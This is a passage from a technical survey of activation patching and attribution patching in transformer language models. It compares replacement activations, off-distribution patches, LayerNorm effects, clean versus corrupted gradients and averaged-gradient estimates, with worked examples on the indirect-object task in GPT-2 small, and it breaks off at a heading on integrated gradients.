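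Noise doesn't always exaggerate, however. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the more concentrated effect.

On IOI, they corrupted the second mention of the giver and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, token replacement found one of the three name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to, but neither of the two heads that detect duplicate names. Noise found one of the duplicate-name heads and no name movers.

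Several measurements suggest that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement keeps this pattern but switches the roles of the two names. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement but only about half after noise. One head in the first layer, which helps with IOI on ordinary prompts, appeared to hurt the model under noise.

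Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no similar token exists or the prompts can't be aligned.

### Finding circuits with different replacements

The most direct comparison of replacements for attribution patching comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. They scored the connections between components using three replacements: the activation on a matched prompt, the mean activation, and an "optimal" constant that they trained to harm the model's task performance as little as possible.

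To test a set of scores, they kept the highest-scoring connections, replaced the activations on all the others, and compared the remaining circuit's logit difference with the full model's. They repeated this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The final score is the average distance from the full model, so 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7.

Scores from matched prompts beat scores from the mean in all 11 combinations of language model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, matched prompts gave 0.03, the mean 0.29 and the optimal constant 0.30 (lower is better). The difference was slight for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder of two sets of science questions, where matched prompts gave 0.18 and the mean 0.20.

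These results favour matched prompts partly because the test removes connections by inserting activations from the matched prompt. Scores computed with matched prompts therefore estimate the same kind of change that the test makes. Mueller and colleagues point this out and say they expected the result.

They also included a model that they had trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could check the scores against the true connections. Here the order reversed. The chance that a true connection ranked above one outside the circuit was 0.78 for the mean, 0.77 for the optimal constant and 0.73 for matched prompts. But exact patching with matched prompts reached only 0.28, possibly because they could only run it on fewer examples. Because the exact method did so much worse than its own approximation, this test is weak evidence about which replacement is better.

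Comparing replacement activations doesn't isolate the gradient's error, because changing the replacement also changes the exact effects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the ablation method partly defines which circuit is optimal, and doesn't recommend a single correct method.

### Activations outside the model's normal range

A patch can put the model into a state that no ordinary input produces, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. This off-distribution objection applies most obviously to zero, mean and noise replacements. Taking the replacement from a real prompt doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the rest of the run still comes from a different prompt.

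*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example of how a patch can combine natural values into an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the origin. Patching a single neuron likewise combines one natural value with others that may never occur alongside it. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any shape of the natural region. They also found that three common interventions on language models moved activations away from the natural distribution.

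Moving an activation outside its natural range isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v doesn't change that layer's output. A patch is harmful when it switches on a computation that stays off for ordinary inputs. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the model's usual mechanism.

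These cases are hard to tell apart by measuring how unusual the patched activation looks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. They set the pathways' thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the pathways had no effect on the unpatched prompts. When a patch produced the expected answer, the researchers could switch off the pathways to see whether the answer depended on them.

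An activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably identify the patches that worked for the wrong reason, by relying on a hidden pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two standard distance measures never scored above 0.62 on any task. They scored only 0.21 to 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, because the patches that relied on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

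*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that its patched, noised and steered activations in Gemma 3 all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. These measurements rule out a very large disturbance, but not a small disturbance in a direction that triggers unusual behaviour.

In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on individual neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% in one test, where a trained intervention couldn't change the directions that normally carry the information. Their check can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their usual range, and they didn't test zero ablation.

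Hidden pathways can also make estimated and exact effects differ. The planted units use ReLU, so their gradient is zero whenever they are inactive. Attribution patching with a gradient from an ordinary run would miss them, while exact patching would include their effect once the patch switches them on. A disagreement can therefore come from an unnatural exact effect as well as from a poor estimate.

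### Two complaints about zero ablation

One complaint about zero ablation is that the gradient estimates its effect poorly. Zhang and Wang found higher error for zero ablation in most of their comparisons. Patching the important components exactly or using a more accurate estimate can address this.

The other complaint is that even the exact effect may be the wrong thing to measure. In the example at the start of this section, setting the head to zero removes the constant 5 along with the information about the giver. Later layers may need that constant to work properly on any prompt. If so, the logit difference would fall, and the head would look important for IOI even if its information about names mattered little. Exact patching would still include this drop, so only a different replacement would help.

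How much this matters depends on the purpose. Molchanov and colleagues wanted to delete parts of a network, so the effect of setting them to zero was exactly the right quantity to measure. For someone studying how a model identifies the indirect object, that measurement includes too much, because it also counts the effect of removing the constant part of the activation. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but it can still create a value halfway between the ones the model uses.

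In Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had similar median errors whether the replacement was zero or an activation from another prompt, so the choice between them should depend mainly on the researcher's question. In GPT-2 small on IOI, attribution patching was less accurate with zero, which is a further reason to avoid zero there.

### What a closely matched prompt leaves out

A matched prompt, by contrast, only tests components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, the estimate and the exact effect are both zero. A head that detects that a name should come next can be essential to IOI, but swapping one name for another won't reveal it if its output stays the same.

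Similarly, Kramár and colleagues point out that a head's query vector may show almost no effect simply because the two prompts produce the same query. They also score the head's output because it gives more information about what the head does, especially when this happens.

The choice of which token to change also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver, they missed most of the name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every method they tried found all three. They were studying the same behaviour, but corrupting the second mention affects which name is repeated, while the other corruption affects what the names are. Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that replacing one name in an IOI prompt with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name, which is easier to do without working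 out who gave the drink.

A low score from a single close pair is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Zhang and Nanda suggest corrupting different tokens in turn, which keeps each gap small and tests for different information with each pair.

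## Choosing what to patch: heads, neurons or the whole residual stream

The same prompt pair can give a small gap for one component and a much larger one for another. Halfway through GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the last token of the IOI prompt includes the summed outputs of 72 heads and six MLPs. Suppose that swapping the name changes each of these 78 outputs by a vector of length 1. Patching one head then involves a gap of length 1. Patching the residual stream applies all 78 changes at once, so the gap is about 8.8 if the changes are roughly orthogonal and 78 if they all point the same way.

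The extreme case is patching the residual stream at the swapped name, before the first layer. This activation is the only difference between the two runs, so replacing it turns one run into the other. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the prompt being patched and −3.5 on the other, the exact effect is −7.

Because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, the accuracy of attribution patching depends on the size of the activation change relative to the stream. A late head usually adds little to the stream, while patching the stream itself can replace most of its contents.

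### Errors by type of component

When introducing attribution patching, Nanda compared estimated and exact effects for IOI in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for head outputs, for queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most whole-layer outputs, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. The residual stream estimates still gave a rough picture of where the information was.

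The first MLP's output is large relative to the residual stream because the stream contains little else at that point. Nanda also suspects that in GPT-2 small this MLP works as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and a point halfway between two of their embeddings needn't represent anything, so a linear approximation between them may be inaccurate.

Nanda showed this with scatter plots. Zhang and Wang later put numbers on it, using factual prompts with one random token. These are their median relative errors:

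| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% | 35.4% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | not reported | 6.2% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Output of a whole MLP | not reported | not reported | 45.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% | not reported |

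The error for the residual stream is about 11 times the error for a head in Pythia-410M and eight times in GPT-2 small. The stream figures come from far fewer measurements (480 in Pythia-410M, against nearly 21,000 for heads), but the 95% confidence interval of 39.5% to 51.3% is far above the figure for heads.

The 45.6% for MLP outputs doesn't fit so well with Nanda's finding that attribution patching worked fine for most layer outputs. The two results come from different models, prompt changes and measures. A few large effects dominate how a scatter plot looks, while a median relative error counts a layer with almost no effect as much as an important one. Anyone patching whole MLPs should probably check some of them with exact activation patching before relying on Nanda's result.

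Splitting the stream into smaller pieces can make the estimates much more accurate. Zhang and Wang did this in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 24,576. They patched about 2,500 of these directions in each of two layers on IOI. The estimated and exact effects matched very closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9996, although correlation is a more forgiving measure than median relative error because it ignores errors that scale every estimate by the same factor.

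### Patching a neuron before or after its activation function

A neuron's activation is one number both before and after the activation function φ, yet the error is about eight times as large before φ as after it. The exact effect is the same at both sites, because replacing the input z with z′ and replacing the output with φ(z′) both make the neuron output φ(z′). The error is larger at z because the gradient-based estimate there approximates φ as well as the rest of the network.

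Suppose a GELU neuron has an input of −2 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and each unit of its output adds 2 to the metric. Its output rises from −0.05 to 0.84, so the exact effect is about +1.77. Attribution patching on the neuron's output gives exactly this value. Attribution patching on its input gives −0.51, which has the wrong sign because GELU slopes slightly downward at −2, where the gradient is taken.

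To leading order, the two relative errors differ by a simple term. With δ the gap in z, and M′ and M″ the derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, the relative error before the activation function is

½δ · φ″(z)/φ′(z) + ½δ · φ′(z) · M″/M′

The second term is roughly the relative error after the activation function, since the output changes by about φ′(z)δ. Patching after the function removes the first term.

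This complicates Zhang and Wang's conclusion that most of the error comes from the network downstream. If it did, moving the patch from before the activation function to after it would make little difference, but the median error falls from 35.2% to 4.3% in Pythia-410M, and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B, where they report equal numbers of measurements at both sites. So the activation function seems to cause most of the error for a typical neuron patched before it. Their test of φ″(z) could miss this because it left out M′.

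Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function for this reason, and there is rarely a reason not to. Two cases need care:

- With mean ablation, the sites are not equivalent, because the average of φ(z) is generally different from φ of the average z. With zero ablation they are, since ReLU, GELU and SiLU all output zero for an input of zero.
- In models with gated MLPs, such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, a neuron's output is φ(u) · v, where u and v are two separate inputs. Replacing u alone leaves v at its old value, so the exact effect changes too. The equivalent site is after the multiplication.

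If only a linear step separates two sites, patching either one gives the same estimate and the same exact effect. For example, Zhang and Wang patch a head before the matrix that projects its output into the residual stream, and patching after that matrix would give the same scores.

Queries and keys have a similar problem, because they feed into the attention softmax. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components attribution patching ranked too low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when replaced.

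### What normalisation does to the gradient

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates and rescales the result to a standard length. Let r be the stream after the subtraction, and r̂ = r/‖r‖ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Apart from a constant, the rescaling step outputs r̂. If the patch changes r by δ, the first-order change in this output is

(δ − (r̂ · δ) r̂)/‖r‖

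The subtracted term is the part of δ parallel to the stream. Removing it is correct for a very small patch, or for a patch of any size that only stretches the stream, because stretching a vector doesn't change its direction. But a large patch that turns the stream also reduces the stream's component in its original direction, and the derivative leaves out this loss.

The last normalisation before the output shows how large the error can be. Ignoring the learned bias, the logit difference there is M(r) = u · r̂ for some fixed vector u. Let the replacement r′ have the same length as r, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

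- the exact effect is M(r′) − M(r),
- the estimate is M(r′) − c · M(r).

Suppose the original logit difference between the two names is 3.5. If the replacement residual stream comes from an unrelated prompt, is orthogonal to the original and gives a logit difference of zero, the exact effect of patching is −3.5 but the estimate is zero. The error is smaller with a matched prompt. If the matched prompt gives a logit difference of −3.5 and its residual stream has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, the exact effect is −7 and the estimate is −6.65.

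Nanda expected patches to the residual stream near the last layer to work almost perfectly, since little computation remains after that point, and was surprised that they didn't. Normalisation matters much less for a single head, because two unrelated directions in a space with 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the derivative usually removes little.

### Holding the normalisation factor fixed

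Nanda suggests treating the factor 1/‖r‖ as a constant in the backward pass. In code, this means stopping the gradient at that factor, or overwriting the factor with its stored value so that no gradient flows through it. The forward pass stays the same. For the last normalisation, the estimate becomes

(‖r′‖/‖r‖) · M(r′) − M(r)

This estimate is exact when the original and replacement streams have the same length, whatever the angle between them, but wrong when the patch changes the length. For example, if the replacement is twice the original, the true effect is zero, but the estimate is now +3.5.

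The remedy therefore assumes that the model doesn't use the length of the residual stream to compute anything. A component could lengthen the stream so that normalisation shrinks everything else in it. When the normalisation factor is held fixed, the gradient doesn't include this shrinkage. Nanda considers the remedy principled if models don't use normalisation this way and "pretty broken" if they do, but leaves open whether they do.

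Kramár and colleagues worked out the errors for a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. They measured the distance between the true output and the estimated one. If the original vector is (1, 0), their formulas give these errors:

| Replacement | Ordinary gradient | Factor held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), small gap at right angles | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (1.1, 0.1), small gap that also lengthens | 0.010 | 0.105 |
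| (0.5, 0.87), same length, turned by 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1), same length, turned by 90° | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0), same direction, twice as long | 0 | 1 |

Holding the factor fixed always helps when the original and replacement activations have equal lengths. It also helps whenever the cosine between them is below ½, except when the replacement reaches further than the original in the original's direction. When the gap between them is small, holding the factor fixed mostly hurts, because the resulting error grows in proportion to the change in length, while the ordinary gradient's error grows with the square of the gap. Kramár and colleagues conclude that holding the factor fixed would be unhelpful for nearly all the heads and neurons they studied but would probably help with the residual stream. They didn't test this on a real model.

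Even for the residual stream, whether fixing the factor helps depends on the prompts. The Gemma 3 streams compared in the previous section mostly had cosines of at least 0.997 and lengths within about 10% of each other. In the toy model, a replacement 10% longer with a cosine of 0.997 gives an error of 0.008 with the ordinary gradient and 0.10 with the factor fixed. Fixing the factor therefore makes most sense for poorly matched prompts, whose streams can point in quite different directions.

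### How much of the error comes from normalisation

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether LayerNorm causes most of the error in attribution patching on the residual stream. It compared GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and a control fine-tuned with LayerNorm left in. Attribution patching gave very similar results in all three models, so most of the error likely comes from the transformer's other nonlinearities.

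Relevance patching has had more success. In GPT-2 small on IOI, *RelP* (2025) found that its scores matched exact patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and the first MLP. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) holds both the normalisation factor and the attention pattern constant, replaces the gradient of each activation function and halves the gradient through gated products. Because relevance patching makes several changes to the backward pass at once, the improvement can't be credited to the normalisation factor alone. Holding the attention pattern constant also means that the score leaves out any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend.

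### Small components, and what their scores don't add up to

Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient-based estimates for small components such as heads and neurons. They are less confident in these estimates for layers or groups of layers, where they suggest ordinary activation patching. This is also practical, because ordinary patching of the residual stream after each layer and at each position of an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small takes 168 forward passes, compared with about half a million for the neurons. On long prompts and large models, even patching layers can take too many passes. For a single prompt pair, they then suggest patching fixed blocks of components together and searching inside the blocks with the largest effects.

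The drawback of patching small components is that their scores can each be accurate and still add up to an inaccurate total. Suppose 12 heads in one layer each change the residual stream by the same vector, and the metric has constant curvature in that direction. Suppose also that patching all 12 together has an estimated effect of 1 and an exact effect of 1.4. Patching one head changes the stream by a twelfth as much, so the curvature error is 144 times smaller: the estimate is 0.0833 and the exact effect is 0.0861. Each head's score is off by only about 3%, but the 12 scores still add up to 1, and even the 12 exact effects add up to only 1.03, compared with 1.4 for patching the heads together.

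Splitting a layer into heads or neurons therefore doesn't improve the estimate for the whole layer, which is the sum of the small scores. The missing 0.37 comes from interactions between the heads, which patching each head separately doesn't capture. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate scores for single components don't show that a circuit will behave as expected when a researcher patches its parts together. To find the joint effect, the researcher has to patch the whole group and rerun the model.

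## Taking the gradient in the clean run or the corrupted run

Most researchers take the gradient in either the clean run or the corrupted run, because one backward pass through either gives the gradients for every component. The choice of run determines which exact effect the score estimates and how steep the metric is where the straight-line extrapolation starts.

### The two conventions

Nanda takes the gradient in the corrupted run to estimate denoising, while Syed et al. and Kramár et al. take it in the clean run to estimate noising. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) also uses the clean run, and studies whether circuits built from such scores reproduce the model's behaviour.

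Nanda prefers denoising because an activation that can flip the answer by itself is stronger evidence than one whose loss only does damage. Kramár and colleagues instead had automated circuit discovery in mind, where the researcher corrupts more and more of the model and checks that the behaviour remains.

Noising has two practical advantages. First, it works without a corrupted prompt. Zero and mean ablation provide a replacement activation but no corrupted run, so the gradient has to come from the clean run. Second, it takes less computation when a researcher compares one clean prompt with many corrupted ones. With 50 corrupted prompts, noising needs one backward pass, while denoising needs 50.

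If a dataset contains every IOI pair in both orders, the choice of run does not affect the size of the average scores. Let A be the prompt whose answer is "Mary" and B the prompt whose answer is "John". Noising with A as the clean prompt and denoising with B as the clean prompt both put B's activation into run A, and only the sign of the metric differs. Every noising score therefore has a matching denoising score of the same size and opposite sign, for exact effects as well as estimates. Nanda recommends using IOI pairs in both orders for a different reason, to cancel the model's general preference for the more common name.

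This doesn't work if the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, because that prompt has no correct answer to swap with the clean prompt's answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the exact noising and denoising rankings agreed poorly for this corruption.

### Two meanings of "the corrupted point"

A gradient "at the corrupted activation" can mean either of two calculations:

- ∇M_clean(a_corrupted): run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite this one component with its corrupted activation, and take the gradient there.
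- ∇M_corrupted(a_corrupted): run the model on the corrupted prompt and take the gradient there, with every component at its corrupted activation.

Taking the gradient in the clean run with one component overwritten by its corrupted activation requires a separate forward and backward pass for each component. The forward pass alone gives M_clean(a_corrupted), and therefore the exact noising effect, so there is no reason to compute the gradient just to estimate that effect. The gradient still helps explain the estimate's error, because it is the slope at the end of the line from the clean activation to the corrupted one.

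One backward pass through the ordinary corrupted run gives the gradient for all components. This gradient is the slope at the start of the denoising patch. It may be a poor estimate of the slope at the end of the noising patch, because all the other heads and neurons have also changed in the corrupted run.

### An AND and an OR

Suppose the metric M depends on two components, x and y, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If M = xy, M is high only when both components are present, like a logical AND. Nanda gives the name mover heads in IOI as an example. Their attention requires both a query that encodes which name is repeated and keys that encode the names' positions.

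The gradient with respect to x is y, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising x takes the metric from 1 × 1 to 0 × 1, a change of −1. Denoising x takes it from 0 × 0 to 1 × 0, a change of 0.

For an OR, let M = x + y − xy, so that either component is enough to give 1. The gradient with respect to x is now 1 − y, and the results reverse:

| Metric | Patch to x | Exact effect | Estimate from the clean run | Estimate from the corrupted run |
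|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising, 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | Denoising, 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | Noising, 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | Denoising, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each run's gradient is exact for the patch made in that run and wrong by 1 for the patch made in the other. This error comes entirely from the change in y between the runs, since both metrics are linear in x once y is fixed.

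The zeros in the exact column are the true effects of patching each component alone, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't remove them. In the AND, denoising gives zero for both x and y, although restoring them together would restore the metric completely. In the OR, noising misses both components in the same way. A researcher who wants to find components of both kinds, those in ANDs and those in ORs, can compute both scores with two forward and two backward passes, and should report them separately because denoising measures the effect of restoring a component and noising measures the effect of corrupting it.

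Backup heads in GPT-2 small provide partial redundancy. When a name mover head stops working, these later heads change their attention and take over part of its job. As a simple model, let the name mover contribute x to the metric and the backup contribute 0.7(1 − x)², with x = 1 in the clean run. Setting x to 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0.7, so the exact effect is −0.3. The slope at x = 1 is 1, because the backup's contribution barely changes when x falls slightly, so the estimate is −1. The slope at x = 0 is −0.4, which would give an estimate of +0.4.

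Both scores are poor estimates of the patch's effect, and one has the wrong sign. Nanda still considers this partly a benefit, because a large score in either direction draws attention to a head whose importance exact patching hides. This helps when making a shortlist of heads.

### The effect of the point alone

To see what the linearization point does by itself, keep the rest of the model fixed and move one number. In the earlier sigmoid example, a patch lowers an attention score from 4 to 0, and the attention weight drops by 0.482. The slope is 0.0177 at the clean end and 0.25 at the corrupted end. Multiplied by the gap of 4, these give

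- an estimated drop of 0.071 from the clean end, about a seventh of the true drop;
- an estimated drop of 1.0 from the corrupted end, about twice the true drop.

The second estimate is impossible, since the weight starts at 0.982 and can't fall below zero.

The reason the errors go in opposite directions is visible in the formulas. With f(t) as the metric a fraction t of the way along the patch, the error from the near end is ∫₀¹ (1 − t) f″(t) dt, as before. Using the slope at the far end instead gives

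f(1) − f(0) − f′(1) = −∫₀¹ t f″(t) dt

If the curvature has the same sign all the way between the clean and corrupted activations, the estimate from one run's gradient is too high and the estimate from the other's is too low, so some methods average the two.

That only applies to two ends of the same line. In a real model the corrupted run usually changes the context too, and then its gradient can't stand in for the far end. Suppose the attention weight multiplies a value v, which is +1 on the clean prompt, where the head copies "Mary", and −1 on the corrupted prompt, where it copies "John". The metric is σ(z) · v, and z again goes from 4 to 0. The noising effect is still −0.482. The gradients give these estimates of it:

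| Where the gradient is taken | Slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.0177 | −0.071 |
| Clean run with only z replaced | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted run | −0.25 | +1.0 |

The corrupted-run estimate has the wrong sign because v has flipped. A user who saw that the clean-run estimate was too small and switched to the corrupted run to avoid the flat part of the sigmoid would get a worse estimate.

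### When the clean gradient is too small

Noising starts from a run in which the model usually does well, often with high confidence. This is exactly where some metrics are flat. Suppose the model chooses between two names, and a patch lowers the logit difference steadily from 4 to 0, taking the probability of the right name from 98% to 50%. The estimate then depends heavily on the metric:

| Metric | Exact change | Estimate from the clean end | Estimate from the far end |
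|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Log probability of the right name | −0.675 | −0.072 | −2.0 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0.603 | 0 | 1.93 |

The slope of the log probability with respect to the logit difference is 1 minus the probability of the right name. The log probability therefore flattens as the model becomes more confident in the right name, which shrinks every component's clean-run score. The logit difference doesn't flatten in this way because it is computed before the final softmax.

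KL divergence is the extreme case, because its gradient in the clean run is exactly zero for every component. For small patches, the divergence grows with the square of the activation change, and a first-order estimate leaves out squared terms. Hanna and colleagues point out that the gradient is no longer zero once the input moves away from the clean prompt. KL divergence can therefore work for denoising, where the gradient comes from the corrupted run.

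Changing the metric doesn't help if the flat region is inside the model. Kramár and colleagues describe a common failure in which an attention weight is saturated on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Based on the gradient in the clean run, changing the query or key should have almost no effect, but the full patch moves the attention elsewhere.

Conversely, a move from a steep region to a flat one makes the estimate too large. Nanda considers this the lesser problem, which makes sense if researchers check the highest-scoring components with exact patching. An overestimate then adds one unnecessary forward pass, while an underestimate can keep an important component off the list, so nobody checks it.

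The choice of corrupted prompt affects whether attribution patching overestimates or underestimates an effect. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03. The model was confident in the clean run and had almost no preference between the two names in the corrupted run. If the metric were log probability, the final softmax would tend to make noising estimates too small and denoising estimates too large. Swapping the two names instead leaves the model confident in both runs, but in different answers.

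Hanna and colleagues also found that clean-run scores worked poorly in practice for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Given "The keys on the cabinet", the model should continue with a plural verb. They built circuits from the highest-scoring of the model's 32,491 connections, corrupted everything else, and checked whether the model still chose the right verb form. Circuits built from clean-run gradients failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. Those gradients had given a low score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which scored highly under exact patching.

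It isn't clear that a flat metric caused this. The metric was the probability of verbs that agree minus the probability of verbs that don't, and it was only 0.16 in the clean run, so the model was far from certain. Nanda also found attribution patching inaccurate at the first MLP on IOI, even with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. A large gap or strong curvature inside the network could explain the failure equally well.

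### When the clean gradient is too large

Syed and colleagues found that clean-run estimates were too large. They tested a four-layer model without MLPs on predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For each connection, they compared the attribution score with the exact effect of corrupting it. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

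The slope alone doesn't show that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the exact effects' spread to the estimates' spread. Here the correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so that ratio is about 1.02. The slope is close to a half because the points are scattered, and it would be just as low if the overestimates and underestimates balanced out. The scatter does show that a single score was a poor guide to the size of that connection's effect.

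The researchers examined the connection with the largest estimate by moving its activation gradually from the clean to the corrupted value and recording the logit difference along the way. Surprisingly, corrupting this connection slightly improved the model's performance. The curve was concave. The logit difference rose at first, but the slope kept falling, so extrapolating in a straight line from the clean end gave too high an estimate. The other outliers they examined behaved similarly. However, these connections all had unusually large estimates, so overestimates are likely to be more common among them than in the model as a whole.

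A concave curve can make an effect look too small as well as too large. In the sigmoid example, the attention weight follows a concave curve as the score falls from 4 to 0, and the clean-end estimate is far too small. The straight-line estimate ends above a concave curve, so it exaggerates the rise if the patch raises the metric and understates the fall if the patch lowers it. Corrupting a helpful component normally lowers the metric, so a concave curve would normally make the component look less important than it is.

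If most components' curves bend in the same direction, most of their errors will have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues, who also take the gradient in the clean run, found that many components' errors on a single prompt share one sign. This suggests that the choice of where to take the gradient can bias a whole set of scores in one direction, as well as add scatter.

The scores were still useful for finding circuits despite the poor match in size. Averaged over three tasks, Syed and colleagues' method was better than the slower automated methods at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out.

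### A test of denoising

Kramár and colleagues briefly compare noising and denoising in an appendix. They used Pythia-12B on IOI prompts and AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, and plotted each component's estimated rank against its exact rank. The agreement between the ranks looked notably worse under denoising, and they say they have no satisfactory explanation. Under noising, the agreement didn't depend much on which of three metrics they used.

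The appendix doesn't specify whether they also moved the gradient to the corrupted run. If they kept it in the clean run, they compared noising estimates with denoising effects, which can differ greatly, as the AND and OR examples show. If they did move it, the prompts may explain the result. In their corrupted prompts, a third person gives the drink, so no name is repeated and little in the prompt favors either of the other two names. Attention split between two names is on the steep part of the softmax, where gradients overestimate the effect of a large patch. Nobody has tested this explanation.

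The result comes from one model, one task and a comparison of plots by eye, so it is weak evidence that denoising is harder to estimate in general. It is still a good reason not to assume that estimates are as accurate under denoising as under noising.

### Choosing the run

Researchers should take the gradient in the clean run to estimate the effect of noising, and in the corrupted run to estimate the effect of denoising. Denoising results also depend on what counts as restoring the behaviour. If the logit difference is −3.5 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the clean run, a patch that only destroys the model's preference between the names brings it to zero. Nanda warns that this looks like 50% recovery, although the patch has supplied no information about the right answer.

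The next step is to check that the metric isn't flat in the chosen run, which mostly requires values already computed in the two forward passes. If the log probability is close to zero, the final softmax is shrinking the attribution scores, and the logit difference is a better metric if the task has a clear wrong answer. If an attention weight is close to 0 or 1 in one run but not in the other, the scores for that head's queries and keys are unreliable, whatever the metric. It is then better to patch those queries and keys exactly, or to take gradients at more points along the same patch, with the rest of the run unchanged.

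## Using both ends or points in between

In the sigmoid example, the gradient from the clean end underestimated the drop and the gradient from the corrupted end overestimated it. Averaging the two improves the estimate, as does taking a single gradient halfway between the two ends. Both work well for one component over a moderate gap. Most published methods apply the idea to the whole model at once, which takes far less compute per component but no longer measures the effect of patching one component alone.

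### Averaging the ends or using the middle

Let f(t) again be the metric a fraction t of the way along the patch, with everything else fixed. Averaging the error formulas for the two ends gives the error of the averaged slope:

f(1) − f(0) − ½[f′(0) + f′(1)] = ∫₀¹ (½ − t) f″(t) dt

The factor ½ − t is positive over the first half of the path and negative over the second, so the effect of constant curvature cancels out and the estimate is exact. This estimate is the trapezoid rule for numerical integration. The midpoint rule, which uses only f′(½), is also exact for constant curvature, because a slope that changes at a steady rate has its average value halfway.

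Any error that remains comes from changes in the curvature. If the third derivative f‴ is roughly constant along the path, the error is

- −f‴/12 for the average of the ends,
- f‴/24 for the halfway gradient.

The midpoint rule uses one gradient, taken halfway between the two activations, instead of averaging the gradients at both ends. For a small gap, its error is about half as large and has the opposite sign. Both errors are approximately proportional to f‴ times the cube of the gap, so halving the gap cuts either error to about an eighth. With a gradient from only one end, halving the gap cuts the error to about a quarter.

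The table applies each choice to an attention weight, σ(z), as a patch lowers the score z.

| Patch to z | True drop | Clean end | Corrupted end | Average of ends | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3.5 | 0.01133 | 0.00883 | 0.01423 | 0.01153 | 0.01122 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.482 | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 0.420 |
| 4 to −4 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 2.000 |

For the short gap, the two errors match the formulas. For the patch from 4 to 0, they still have opposite signs, but the halfway gradient is now less accurate than the average. It is 13% too low, while the average is 11% too high.

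Both rules fail for the patch from 4 to −4. The curve is flat at each end and steep in between, so the average of the end gradients misses the steep part, while using the halfway gradient overestimates the drop by applying the steep slope to the whole path. The two end gradients give the same estimate, but it is only about a seventh of the true drop, so agreement between the ends is no evidence that either is right. Real models can produce this shape, since the output along a line between two prompts' activations often stays nearly constant on either side of one sharp boundary.

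Neither rule saves work when measuring the total effect of a single component, because one forward pass already gives that effect exactly. The rules are useful when one run can be used for many components, or when a researcher wants to divide a component's effect among its coordinates.

### Integrated gradients for one component

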